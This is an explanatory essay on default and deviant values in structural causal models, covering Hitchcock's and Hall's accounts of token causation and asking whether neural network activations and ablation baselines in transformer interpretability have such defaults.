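# Default and deviant values in causal models, and whether neural network activations have them

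## What are structural causal models, and how does a neural network become one?

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, with an equation for each dependent variable that determines its value from the values of others. Philosophers use these models to analyse what it takes for one event to cause another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use them to describe what each part of a network contributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* (2018), the method began in the 1920s, mainly with the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the details of the version that philosophers now use.

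Some philosophers think a causal model needs more than variables and equations. Christopher Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, argued that it should also specify which value of each variable is the default, roughly the value to expect when nothing intervenes, and which values are deviations from it. Ned Hall and Peter Menzies made related proposals. Their examples mostly concern things with a fairly clear resting condition, such as a person who may or may not act. It is much less clear whether a neural network's activations, which vary continuously, have such a condition.

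### Variables, equations and interventions

The encyclopedia entry uses a gas grill to introduce the formalism. The knob can be at 0 (off), 1, 2 or 3 (high), and the gas level and the flame have the same four settings. The gas is connected (1) or not (0), the igniter is pressed or not, the meat is on the grill or not, and the meat ends up anywhere from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations link these variables:

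- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The gas level, the flame and the state of the meat are *endogenous* variables, because other variables in the model determine their values. The other four are *exogenous*, meaning their values come from outside the model. Given the exogenous values, the equations determine the rest. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

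Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment statement in a programming language. Unlike in algebra, the right-hand side determines the left, and never the reverse. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, defines an *intervention* as forcing a variable to one of its values, which cuts it off from the variables that normally determine it and leaves every other equation unchanged. To set the flame to low in the grill model, one replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays on high and the gas level stays at 3, because neither depends on the flame.

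Interventions also define the arrows in the diagrams that usually accompany these models. An arrow runs from X to Y, and X is a *parent* of Y, if changing X by intervention changes Y when all the other variables are held fixed in at least one setting. The igniter is a parent of the flame even though pressing it does nothing when the gas is off.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. The grill model has no variable for oxygen, and it works only because there is enough oxygen for a flame. Someone investigating a grill that went out in a sealed room would want to include that variable.

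### A cause on which the effect does not depend

The equations give the result of every intervention the model can represent, but they do not determine what caused what on a particular occasion. That relation is called *token causation*, or actual causation, as in the claim that the poisoning caused this death. Hitchcock argues that the model alone provides much of the practical value of causal knowledge, such as predicting outcomes and knowing which interventions would change them. Token causation matters mainly after the event, when people ask which of several actions was responsible.

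The obvious way to define token causation using the equations is by *counterfactual dependence*. Y depends counterfactually on X if setting X to some other value by intervention would have changed Y. The simplest theory equates causation with this dependence. On that theory, the poisoning caused the death because there would have been no death without it.

Hitchcock tests the simple theory on a case that he calls Early Preemption. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not done it, Backup would have, and Victim would have died anyway. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Backup does, and D be 1 if Victim dies, with 0 for the alternative in each case. The model is:

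- A = 1
- B = not-A
- D = A or B

Solving the equations from the top gives A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1, which is what happened. The table shows what several interventions would have produced.

| Intervention | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set D to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 0 leaves D at 1, so the death does not depend on Assassin's act. Nearly everyone still judges that Assassin killed Victim, so the simple theory misses a real cause. The last row shows again that the equations run in only one direction. If Victim had somehow survived, Assassin would still have poisoned the coffee.

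The third row suggests a repair. If we hold Backup's inaction fixed as it actually was, the death does depend on Assassin. Halpern and Pearl built a definition of this sort, in which A causes B if B depends on A under some suitable contingency, but it is hard to say which contingencies are suitable. Defaults were introduced because of a deeper difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock report that Hall, Hitchcock and others found pairs of situations whose equations have the same form, although people make different causal judgments about them. A definition based only on the equations can't get both situations right, so the model needs something more. A distinction between default and deviant values is one candidate.

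### Neuron diagrams and the labels 0 and 1

Philosophers drew these cases as *neuron diagrams* before structural equations became common in philosophy, and to some extent they still do. David Lewis introduced the diagrams in 1986, and they were widely used in the debate by the time of Hitchcock's essay *What's Wrong with Neuron Diagrams?* Each circle stands for a neuron that either fires or stays dormant. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first neuron, if it fires, stimulates the second, and a line ending in a dot means that it inhibits the second. The diagrams are used to show what would have happened if things had gone differently, and have little to do with brains or artificial neural networks.

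As Hitchcock notes, a neuron in these diagrams fires only if another neuron stimulates it. It needs no stimulus to stay dormant, so every diagram has a built-in asymmetry between the two states, which bears directly on defaults. The rule also means that the model of Early Preemption can't be drawn using only its own variables. In the equations, B takes the value 1 when its only parent, A, is 0, so a drawing with just those neurons would show B firing with nothing to stimulate it. The drawing needs another neuron that fires and stimulates B, perhaps representing Backup's readiness to kill, and an inhibiting line from A to B.

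A variable with the values 0 and 1 has no such asymmetry. Hall points out that the labels 0 and 1 mean nothing in themselves. In Early Preemption, for example, we can replace B with a variable C that is 1 if Backup holds off and 0 if Backup poisons the coffee. The equations become C = A and D = A or not-C. The story and all its counterfactuals stay the same, but when A is 0, the variable for Backup is now 0 instead of 1. Anyone who read "0" as "nothing happens" would therefore interpret Backup's behavior differently in each version. Hitchcock writes 0 for the default value in most of his examples, but only as a convention, after deciding on other grounds which value is the default. McDonald also cautions that having the value 0 is different from having no value.

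Reading 0 as "off" is more tempting in a neural network, because its zeros are real quantities that enter into sums and products.

### A transformer as a causal model

A neural network is in one respect well suited to causal modelling, because its equations are already written down. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the simplest version. The first layer takes an input X and produces the activations H1 = f1(X), the second layer produces H2 = f2(H1), and the output is Y = f3(H2). The input is exogenous, the activations and the output are endogenous, and each layer's function is a structural equation. The model is deterministic, so the same input under the same intervention always gives the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the standard framing in mechanistic interpretability, with activations as the variables and the network's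 computation graph as the causal graph.

Most current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first splits the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation. A *token embedding* assigns a vector to each token. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

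Each layer adds to the streams in two steps, starting with attention. The layer has several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier token positions, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the streams at those positions, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information moves from one token to another through these heads.

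The second step is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, breaks it into separate neurons. Write x for the stream as it enters the layer, h for the stream after attention, and x′ for the stream as it leaves. LN stands for *layer normalisation*, which rescales a vector to a standard size before each step. Then:

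- h = x + Attn(LN(x))
- a = φ(w · LN(h)), for each neuron
- x′ = h + the sum of a × c over all neurons

Here w is a vector that determines which inputs drive the neuron, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The activation a is a single number that sets how much of the vector c the neuron adds to the stream. Because w and c are trained weights, they belong to the equations, and only the activations vary from input to input.

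Oskin's main model follows the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. It has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons at every token position. Each head and neuron can be a variable, or a modeller could use one variable for a whole layer, as Asiaee does. Halpern and Hitchcock's view of variable choice would allow either.

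Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis because, apart from a variable scaling factor, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. But the scaling factor matters in a causal model because it depends on the whole stream. A change to one head's output will usually alter, at least a little, the input to every neuron downstream, including neurons whose w is unrelated to what the head added.

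Interventions on a neural network's variables are easy and exact. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with the weather and the economy, where nobody can precisely measure or set the small-scale variables. They also say that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but those facts alone are not very informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on a single artificial neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, which only reproduces the architecture, where almost every variable is an ancestor of the output.

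So the interesting questions about networks look more like questions about token causation, such as whether this head caused the model to produce this word on this prompt. Early Preemption has a counterpart in networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing a component sometimes fails to change a network's behaviour because redundant pathways compensate. The paper classifies this as overdetermination, meaning that each of several pathways is sufficient on its own. But if a later component changes its output only once the earlier one is removed, the structure is closer to Assassin and Backup.

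### What to put in place of an activation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the general form of a counterfactual question about a component: given the observed input and output, what would the output have been if the component had taken some other value, with all external factors held fixed? Assassin has only one other value, but an activation has indefinitely many, and the answer can depend on which one is chosen.

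Counterfactual dependence, as defined above, requires only that *some* other value would have made a difference. This is a very weak test for a real-valued activation, because setting almost any component to a large enough number will change the output. Hitchcock recognizes the problem for variables with more than two values and asks how much dependence, and what kind, causation requires, but he gives no comprehensive answer.

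Interpretability researchers have to pick a value in order to run the experiment at all. An *ablation* replaces a component's activation with another value, to see what the component contributes, and three choices are common:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average over some set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* sets it to the value the component takes on a different input.

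All three are interventions in the same sense as in the grill model, but they correspond to different counterfactuals. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 and has an activation of 2.5 on the current prompt. Zero ablation lowers it by 2.5 and mean ablation by 0.5. If its activation on another prompt is 4.0, resampling from that prompt raises it by 1.5. Each experiment could fairly be described as testing "what would have happened without this neuron's contribution", and the structural equations give no reason to prefer one over the others.

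In one of Lewis's neuron diagrams this choice never comes up, because "without the neuron firing" can only mean that the neuron is dormant. Interpretability researchers doubt that a neural network has an equivalent "off" state. Oskin writes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to put some other value in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation for its main experiments, calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. These remarks are about experimental method. They leave open whether a continuous activation has a default by a philosopher's criteria, which might be easier or harder to meet.

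## How does Hitchcock separate default from deviant values?

In a story that Hitchcock calls Omission, Assassin poisons Victim's coffee. Bodyguard has an antidote that would neutralise the poison, but she doesn't use it, and Victim dies. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if Victim dies. The model is:

- A = 1
- B = 0
- D = A and not-B

Victim would have lived if Assassin had not poisoned the coffee, and also if Bodyguard had used the antidote. The death therefore depends counterfactually on both the poisoning and Bodyguard's inaction.

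Most people still feel a difference between them. Some philosophers explain it by denying that a failure to act can cause anything, but others count omissions as causes, and Hitchcock doesn't take a side. He wants to explain the difference, which both camps can recognise. "Assassin poisoned the coffee and Victim died" is a complete story, but "Bodyguard withheld the antidote and Victim died" is incomplete because it leaves out what killed Victim. To make completeness precise, Hitchcock first needs to say which value of each variable is the default.

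### States that sustain themselves

Hitchcock defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. Any other value is deviant. He ties the expected value to *self-sustaining* states. A system in such a state stays there without any cause other than the state itself.

We learn from a theory, either scientific or everyday, which states sustain themselves. In Newtonian physics, velocity sustains itself because an object keeps moving at the same velocity if nothing acts on it, whereas the object accelerates only while a force acts on it.

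A variable's default value can differ from one theory to another. In everyday thinking about living things, people stay alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. A physiologist knows that staying alive takes constant work by delicate systems, as well as food and air from outside, and might well treat death as the default. Hitchcock considers letting only genuine laws of nature determine the defaults, but he doubts that this would work for his purpose, because a theory that leaves out everyday beliefs is unlikely to match everyday causal judgments.

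The same state can also be a default in one story and deviant in another. In the poisoning stories, the default is that Victim is alive. In the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, Lazarus starts out dead, and without Jesus we would expect him to stay dead. More accurately, then, the default is for a person to remain alive or dead, whichever they were at the start of the story.

Hitchcock introduces *inertial variables* for cases like this. Suppose a model includes an object's velocity at time t and again at a later time t′. In Aristotle's physics the default velocity at t′ is zero, because objects come to rest unless something keeps them moving. Newtonian physics has no default velocity of that kind. The default at t′ is whatever the velocity was at t:

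Def(V at t′) = V at t

If the object is moving at 5 metres per second at t, its default velocity at t′ is also 5, and velocities of 0 and 8 are both deviant. A transformer's residual stream is an obvious candidate for an inertial variable, because it also keeps its value except for what each layer adds.

Alongside the definition, Hitchcock offers several rules of thumb:

- Temporary actions and events tend to be deviant.
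- Human actions that require voluntary movement are deviant, while anything a person can do by keeping still is a default.
- Deviant outcomes usually seem to need an explanation, and default outcomes often don't.
- Deviant values often correspond to positive events and defaults to absences, but not always.

In Omission, these all give the same result. Poisoning the coffee, giving the antidote and dying are the deviant values, and 0 is the default for all three variables.

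Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, suggests another test based on what comes to mind when we suppose that a value had been different. If we imagine that a chef had not poisoned the president's food, we picture him cooking an ordinary meal. If we imagine that Ali is *not* just standing about doing nothing, no particular alternative comes to mind, which suggests that doing nothing is the default for Ali.

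Gallow also describes a variable for which the test doesn't single out one default value. A switch sends current to a lamp through either a left or a right wire. The switch stays in either position until somebody moves it, and neither position seems more of a default than the other. In Hitchcock's framework, Def(X) is a set of values, so a model could list both positions as defaults. It could also treat the switch as inertial, with its earlier position as the default.

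### The Principle of Sufficient Reason

Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Hitchcock borrows the name for a narrower principle about deviant values: if all of a variable's parents take default values, the variable takes a default value too. In symbols, for a variable X with the equation X = f(P1, ..., Pn):

if every Pi is in Def(Pi), then f(P1, ..., Pn) is in Def(X)

A variable with parents in the model can therefore take a deviant value only if at least one of its parents does. Variables without parents satisfy the principle automatically. Neuron diagrams use a version of the same idea, since a neuron in them fires only when another neuron stimulates it.

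Hitchcock doesn't require every model to satisfy the principle. Early Preemption violates it, because Backup poisons the coffee when Assassin does nothing. Hitchcock takes a violation to mean that the modeller has left something out, in this case whatever makes Backup ready to kill.

The principle leads to a test for whether a causal story is complete. To ask whether X caused Y, start with the *causal network* connecting them, which contains X, Y and every variable on a path of arrows from X to Y. Call this set N. The network is *self-contained* if every variable in N that has parents in N takes a default value when:

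- all its parents in N take default values, and
- any parents outside N keep their actual values.

So a self-contained network has to satisfy the Principle of Sufficient Reason only for influences within it, while everything outside the network stays as it actually was.

Hitchcock's main thesis, which he labels TC for "token causation", is that counterfactual dependence and causation coincide in self-contained networks. Suppose that X = x and Y = y in the actual situation, and that the network connecting X to Y is self-contained. Then:

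X = x is a token cause of Y = y if and only if, for some x′ other than x, setting X to x′ would give Y a value other than y

The reasoning is that in a self-contained network, the pattern of dependence comes from the causal connection between the two events. If the network is not self-contained, something outside it may be creating a dependence that would not otherwise exist, or hiding one that would. There are four possible combinations:

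| Network connecting X to Y | Y depends on X | Y does not depend on X |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | X = x is a cause | X = x is not a cause |
| Not self-contained | Parasitic dependence, no verdict from TC | No verdict from TC, so another theory has to decide |

### The poisoning and the missing antidote

In Omission, the network connecting the poisoning to the death contains only A and D, because B is not on a path between them. If A is set to its default of 0 and B stays at its actual value of 0, then D = (0 and not-0) = 0. D takes its default value when A does, so the network is self-contained. The death also depends on A, so by TC the poisoning caused it.

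The network connecting Bodyguard's inaction to the death contains B and D. B has its default value, 0. A is outside this network and keeps its actual value of 1, so D = (1 and not-0) = 1. The death is deviant even though its only parent in the network has its default value, so the network is not self-contained. The death still depends on B, since setting B to 1 would have saved Victim.

Hitchcock calls this *parasitic dependence*. The death depends on Bodyguard's inaction only because Assassin had already started a separate process that would kill Victim. Without the poison, Victim would have survived whether or not Bodyguard used the antidote.

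An outcome can depend parasitically on an action as well as on an omission. Suppose Bodyguard does give the antidote, and Victim survives. The survival depends on what Bodyguard did. But if B is set to its default of 0, with A still at 1, Victim dies. The network connecting B to D is again not self-contained, so the dependence is parasitic, as it was when Bodyguard did nothing. Assassin's poisoning clearly did not cause the survival in this version, because the network connecting A to D is self-contained and Victim would have survived with or without the poison.

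### A default that is not an absence

Hitchcock uses a case called Background to separate defaults from absences. Assassin poisons the coffee, and the poison kills Victim only because normal digestion carries it into his bloodstream. The variable B is 0 if Victim's digestion works normally and 1 if it doesn't. Digestion is an active process, but working digestion is the default because it continues on its own unless something interferes with it.

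The equation D = A and not-B is the same as before, and so are the results. The poisoning is a cause of the death, while the death has only a parasitic dependence on digestion. Hitchcock thinks this captures the ordinary distinction between causes and background conditions, as when we blame a forest fire on a careless smoker and not on the oxygen in the air.

If absences were always defaults, the result would be different, even though the events and counterfactuals would be the same. Let C be 1 if digestion works and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the default. The equation is now D = A and C. Setting C to 0 gives D = 0, so the network connecting C to D is self-contained. The death depends on C, so by TC digestion is a cause of death, just as the poison is.

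### A variable with three values

Most of Hitchcock's variables have two values. The exception comes in a case called Affecting, in which Assassin's poison normally causes a painful death. Bodyguard adds a weak antidote that can't save Victim but does make his death painless. D now has three values: 0 if Victim survives, 1 if he dies painfully, and 2 if he dies painlessly. Survival is the only default, so Def(D) = {0} and Dev(D) = {1, 2}. The equations are:

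- A = 1
- B = 1
- D = A × (B + 1)

The actual value of D is 2. Without the antidote D would have been 1, and without the poison it would have been 0, so D depends on both acts. Setting A to its default gives D = 0, which is D's default, so the network from A to D is self-contained and the poisoning is a cause of the painless death. Setting B to its default gives D = 1, which is still deviant, so D depends only parasitically on Bodyguard's act.

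This fits how people would describe the case. Bodyguard affected how Victim died, but we wouldn't normally say that she caused his death. Her act moves D from one deviant value to another, while Assassin's moves it from the default to a deviant value. To apply the test, we only need to know whether D is at its default, not which kind of death is more deviant.

### Where equations alone give the wrong answer

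Defaults are supposed to distinguish situations whose equations have the same form. Livengood and Rose (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, take a pair of such situations from Eric Hiddleston. One is ordinary overdetermination. In Hitchcock's version, Assassin and a second poisoner, Badgirl, each put a lethal dose in the coffee at the same time. The equations are A = 1, B = 1 and D = A or B.

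In the other situation, Bogus Prevention, Assassin has a change of heart and does not poison the coffee. Bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and Victim survives. With the original meanings of the variables, the equations are A = 0, B = 1, and D = A ∧ ¬B.

Relabelling the variables makes the match clear. Let R be 1 if Assassin refrains, and let S be 1 if Victim survives. Then R = 1, B = 1 and S = R or B, which is the same form as the two-poisoner case. Most people say that both poisoners caused the death, but it would be odd to say that the antidote caused Victim to survive, since his life was never in danger.

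Theories like Halpern and Pearl's, which look for dependence under some suitable contingency, have trouble with this pair of cases. The death depends on Assassin's poison if we remove Badgirl's dose, so both poisonings count as causes. By the same method, the survival depends on the antidote if we suppose there was poison, so the antidote counts as a cause too.

TC avoids the unwanted result that the antidote causes Victim's survival in Bogus Prevention. Setting B to 0 while A stays at 0 leaves Victim alive, so the network connecting the antidote to the survival is self-contained. Since the survival does not depend on the antidote, the antidote is not a cause. In the two-poisoner case, setting A to 0 while B stays at 1 leaves Victim dead, so the network is not self-contained and TC does not apply. Hitchcock can then use a theory like Halpern and Pearl's to count both poisoners as causes.

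Inertial variables do similar work in a case called Late Preemption. Victim drinks coffee at noon that contains two poisons. Assassin's kills within an hour, and Badgirl's takes between one and two hours. Victim is dead by 1:00, so Assassin killed him and Badgirl didn't, although he would have been dead by 2:00 in any case. Let D1 be 1 if he is dead at 1:00, and D2 be 1 if he is dead at 2:00. The equations are:

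- A = 1
- B = 1
- D1 = A
- D2 = B or D1

D2 is inertial, with Def(D2) = D1, because someone who is dead at 1:00 will still be dead at 2:00. If B is set to its default of 0, D1 keeps its actual value of 1, so D2 is 1, which is its default. The network connecting Badgirl's poisoning to D2 is therefore self-contained. Since D2 does not depend on B, her poisoning is not a cause of his being dead at 2:00.

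If D2 had a fixed default of 0, the same network would not be self-contained, and TC could no longer rule out Badgirl as a cause. Assassin's network is not self-contained, because if A is 0, D1 is also 0, and being dead at 2:00 is then a deviation. Another theory can therefore still count him as a cause.

### How far the account goes

Hitchcock leaves open whether parasitic dependence is causation. He regards this as a matter of intuition, and points out that people already disagree about omissions and preventions. He suspects that no single coherent concept underlies our causal judgments, and claims only that people are strongly inclined to judge in line with TC, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh that inclination.

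Hitchcock also discusses a case, raised by a referee, in which TC seems to go wrong. Assassin poisons the coffee, and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise the poison. Each bodyguard's network is self-contained and Victim's survival depends on neither of them, so under TC neither caused Victim to survive. Hitchcock concedes that this may seem counterintuitive, but replies that people are less inclined to see causation here than in the case of two poisoners. He adds that if the model includes the state of the coffee after each antidote goes in, the bodyguard who acted first counts as a cause under TC.

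That reply relies on adding variables, which can change the verdict in other cases too. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, objects that the verdicts of existing theories, including Hitchcock's, change when a modeller adds or removes inessential variables. A robbery from Gallow's later paper illustrates the problem. Dalton disables a museum's alarm, the alarm stays silent, and James steals the jewels. Let K be 1 if Dalton disables the alarm, L be 1 if it sounds, and J be 1 if James gets the jewels, with 0 as the default for each. The equations are K = 1, L = not-K and J = not-L.

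If K is 0, the alarm sounds, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and the theft has only a parasitic dependence on what Dalton did. If the modeller leaves out the alarm and writes J = K, however, J takes its default when K does. The network is then self-contained, and by TC Dalton's act is a straightforward cause of the theft. Hitchcock could reply that the shorter model is inappropriate, because he requires a model to include enough variables to capture the essential structure. But he also says that choosing an appropriate model is more an art than a science, which leaves much to the modeller's judgement, especially for a neural network.

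The choice of defaults is also less certain than the poisoning cases suggest. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested TC against ordinary people's judgments using a story about two employees, Lauren and Jane. Their company's computer system crashes if two people are logged in at once. Lauren has permission to log in and Jane does not. Both log in, and it crashes.

Logging in is a temporary, voluntary act, so not logging in is the default for both women under Hitchcock's rules of thumb. Each network is then self-contained and the crash depends on each woman's login, so TC implies that both women caused it. But on average, the 72 participants disagreed that Lauren caused the crash and agreed that Jane did. Their mean ratings were 2.42 for Lauren and 5.21 for Jane, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

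One could defend TC by making "logs in" the default for Lauren, because what she did needs no explanation. The crash would then have only a parasitic dependence on her logging in. But Livengood and colleagues also ran a version that didn't mention permission, and the average was 2.70 for both women. The original defaults would make both women causes in this version, since no rule sets them apart, but participants said that neither was. Livengood and Rose noted that if "logs in" is the default for both, the data support TC after all. I think this is a more serious problem for the definition than for TC, because if we can choose the defaults after seeing people's answers, those answers are no longer much of a test.

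TC also inherits the unsettled question of how much dependence is enough when variables have many values. Affecting is easy to handle because survival is the only default value and all the others are deviant. For other cases, Hitchcock thinks it may help to state what is being compared, though he doesn't turn this into a general rule. For example, the poisoning caused Victim to die painlessly rather than survive, but not to die painlessly rather than painfully.

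Gallow goes further and proves two results within his own theory of causation. One covers self-contained networks in which every variable has exactly one default. If we compare two values of the cause in such a network, and one of them is the default, then the cause's having one value rather than the other caused the effect if and only if the effect depends on that difference.

The other result replaces the division between default and deviant with an ordering, in which some values are more default than others. Gallow calls a network *self-sustained* if moving some of a variable's parents to more default values always either leaves the variable unchanged or makes it more default too. Suppose values closer to zero are more default. The equation Y = 2X passes this test, because moving X from 4 to 1 moves Y from 8 to 2. Y = 5 − X fails, because the same change moves Y from 1 to 4. Gallow shows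 that in self-sustained networks, counterfactual dependence is again both necessary and sufficient for causation. Applying this to a real-valued activation would still require a reason to rank some activations as more default than others, but not a sharp line between default and deviant values.

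## How does Hall use default states to find causes?

Hitchcock uses default values to check whether a causal story is complete, whereas Ned Hall uses them to decide which hypothetical changes to a situation can reveal a cause. In Early Preemption, the death doesn't depend on Assassin's poison, because Backup was ready to step in. If Backup had never been ready, the death would depend on the poison. Supposing this only removes something from the situation. Hall thinks we can't learn anything about actual causes from suppositions that add something, such as a burglar who never existed.

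We need to know the default state of each part of the situation to tell the two kinds of change apart. Hall (2007) argues in *Structural equations and causation* that the usual accounts based on structural equations fail because they leave out these default states.

### What a system does when nothing acts on it

Hall identifies a system's default state by asking what the system would do if nothing acted on it, and he counts any other state as a deviation. A ball at rest on a level table would stay there, and a neuron in a neuron diagram would stay dormant.

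To act on something is to cause something, so the test relies on the notion Hall is trying to explain, as he admits. Hitchcock's definition is also circular, since it mentions intervening causes. This circularity is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to define causation using only laws and counterfactuals. It matters less for working out what caused what on a particular occasion, because we can know that a neuron stays dormant without a stimulus before we know which of two neurons made a third one fire.

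Hall considers two ways of defining defaults without causal language and finds neither sufficient. One is to define the default as whatever the system would do in an otherwise empty environment. This suits Newtonian objects but not people, because emptying a person's environment takes away her air, which is very different from leaving her alone. She would die within minutes, but in the poisoning stories Victim's default is to be alive.

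The other is to equate the default with an absence of change. That works for the ball on the table, but an object can also change without outside influence, or stay the same because of it. An object coasting through space changes its position with nothing acting on it. A hovering helicopter stays in place only because its rotor keeps pushing air downwards.

Hall's own test also needs a context, because "nothing acts on it" has to mean something like "nothing beyond the standing conditions", and those vary with the question. Nothing can get in to disturb a rock on the floor of a sealed room, so its default seems to be to stay where it is, even though the earth is pulling it down and the floor is pushing it up. Someone who wants to know why the rock moved can accept that default because they take the floor for granted. If an engineer wants to know what stops the rock from falling into the cellar,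 the floor is no longer a standing condition, so the default is falling.

The default also depends on the kind of thing involved. An ordinary neuron in these diagrams becomes dormant again when the stimulus ends. We could instead stipulate that the neurons behave like switches, each staying on or off until something changes it. The default for such a neuron is to stay as it is, which makes it an inertial variable in Hitchcock's terms.

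### Matching equations, different causes

Hall argues that equations are not enough to find causes. He uses neuron diagrams whose equations and actual values match after relabelling, even though different things seem to be causes in them. A pair of diagrams with five neurons each can show this. Each neuron has a variable that is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't.

In the first diagram, B and C both fire, and either of them alone would make D fire. E is a stubborn neuron that fires only if A and D both stimulate it. The equations are:

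- A = 1, B = 1, C = 1
- D = B or C
- E = A and D

In the second diagram, A alone is enough to make E fire, unless D inhibits E. D fires if B stimulates it and C doesn't inhibit it. This time B is dormant:

- A = 1, B = 0, C = 1
- D = B and not-C
- E = A and not-D

C seems to be a cause of E's firing in the first diagram, where E needs a stimulus from both C and another neuron. In the second diagram, E fires because of A. C is not a cause there, since it only protects E from a threat that never appears.

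We can relabel two variables in the second diagram so that B* is 1 if B stays dormant and D* is 1 if D stays dormant. The equations become D* = B* OR C, and E = A AND D*, and every variable has the value 1. This model is identical to that of the first diagram, so any rule that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat C the same way in both diagrams.

The previous section described a similar match between Bogus Prevention and the case of two poisoners. One could object that the model there leaves out what happens inside the coffee. That objection is harder to make here, because every neuron already has a variable and we can stipulate that nothing else happens. The relabelling hides that B = 1 in the first diagram means a neuron fires, while B* = 1 in the second means a neuron does nothing.

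### Reductions

We can generate variants of the actual situation in a model by changing one or more exogenous variables and letting the equations determine the rest. Hall calls a variant a *reduction* if every variable in it has either its actual value or its default value. A reduction may leave out some of what actually happened, but it adds nothing new.

Suppose that events C and E both occurred. On Hall's account, C is a cause of E if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

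- E depends counterfactually on C in the actual situation.
- There is a reduction in which C and E both still occur, and in which E depends counterfactually on C.

Hall's neuron diagram for early preemption shows why the second condition is there. Neurons A and C both fire. C stimulates D, which stimulates E. A would have stimulated B, which would also have stimulated E, but C inhibits B. In terms of the poisoning story, C is Assassin's act, A is Backup's readiness, and B is Backup's own poisoning. The equations are:

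- A = 1, C = 1
- D = C
- B = A and not-C
- E = B or D

The default is 0 for every neuron. There are four possible combinations of starting values:

| A | C | B | D | E | Is it a reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, this is the actual situation |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, because B fires |

E does not depend on C in the actual situation, because B would have fired if C hadn't. But if A is dormant, as in the second row, C and E still fire, and every neuron is in its actual or default state. Setting C to 0 then gives the third row, where E is dormant, so C is a cause of E.

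A is not a cause of E. When C fires, E fires with or without A. When C is dormant, E does depend on A, but that comparison starts from the last row, where B fires. The last row is not a reduction, because B was dormant in the actual situation, which is also its default. This result fits the judgment that Assassin, not Backup's readiness, killed Victim.

The account also distinguishes the two matching diagrams. In the first, we can return B to its default, and E then depends on C. In the second, B is already at its default, so no reduction contains a firing B, and E doesn't depend on C in any of them.

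If the neurons behave like switches, the same equation can give yet another result. Take E = A or C, with A = 1 and C = 1. For ordinary neurons that both stimulate E, setting A to 0 gives a reduction in which E depends on C, so C is a cause. Now suppose E is a switch and A represents its state a moment earlier. Because the switch had already been on for some time when C signaled it to turn on, the default value of A is 1. No reduction has A = 0, so C is not a cause of the switch being on, which seems right because the signal changed nothing.

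### Having enough variables

These verdicts hold only if the model is detailed enough. Suppose someone leaves B and D out of the early preemption model and writes E = A or C. Setting C to 0 now gives A = 1, C = 0 and E = 1. Every variable has its actual or default value, so this looks like a reduction in which E depends on A. Backup's readiness would then be a cause of the death.

The variant looks like a reduction only because the model has no variable for B, the neuron that would have started firing. Hall therefore requires a model to contain enough variables that a non-reduction does not appear to be a reduction. He also has a related requirement, called extendability, that adding variables to a suitable model should not overturn its causal verdicts. Here, putting B back overturns the verdict on A, so the smaller model was not suitable.

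Leaving out variables can also cause the opposite error, where Hall's account misses a cause. In Hitchcock's three-variable model of Early Preemption, Assassin's act is the only exogenous variable. The only variant in which he still poisons the coffee is the actual situation, where the death does not depend on him, so Hall's account does not count him as a cause. We need a separate variable for Backup's readiness so that we can set it to its default.

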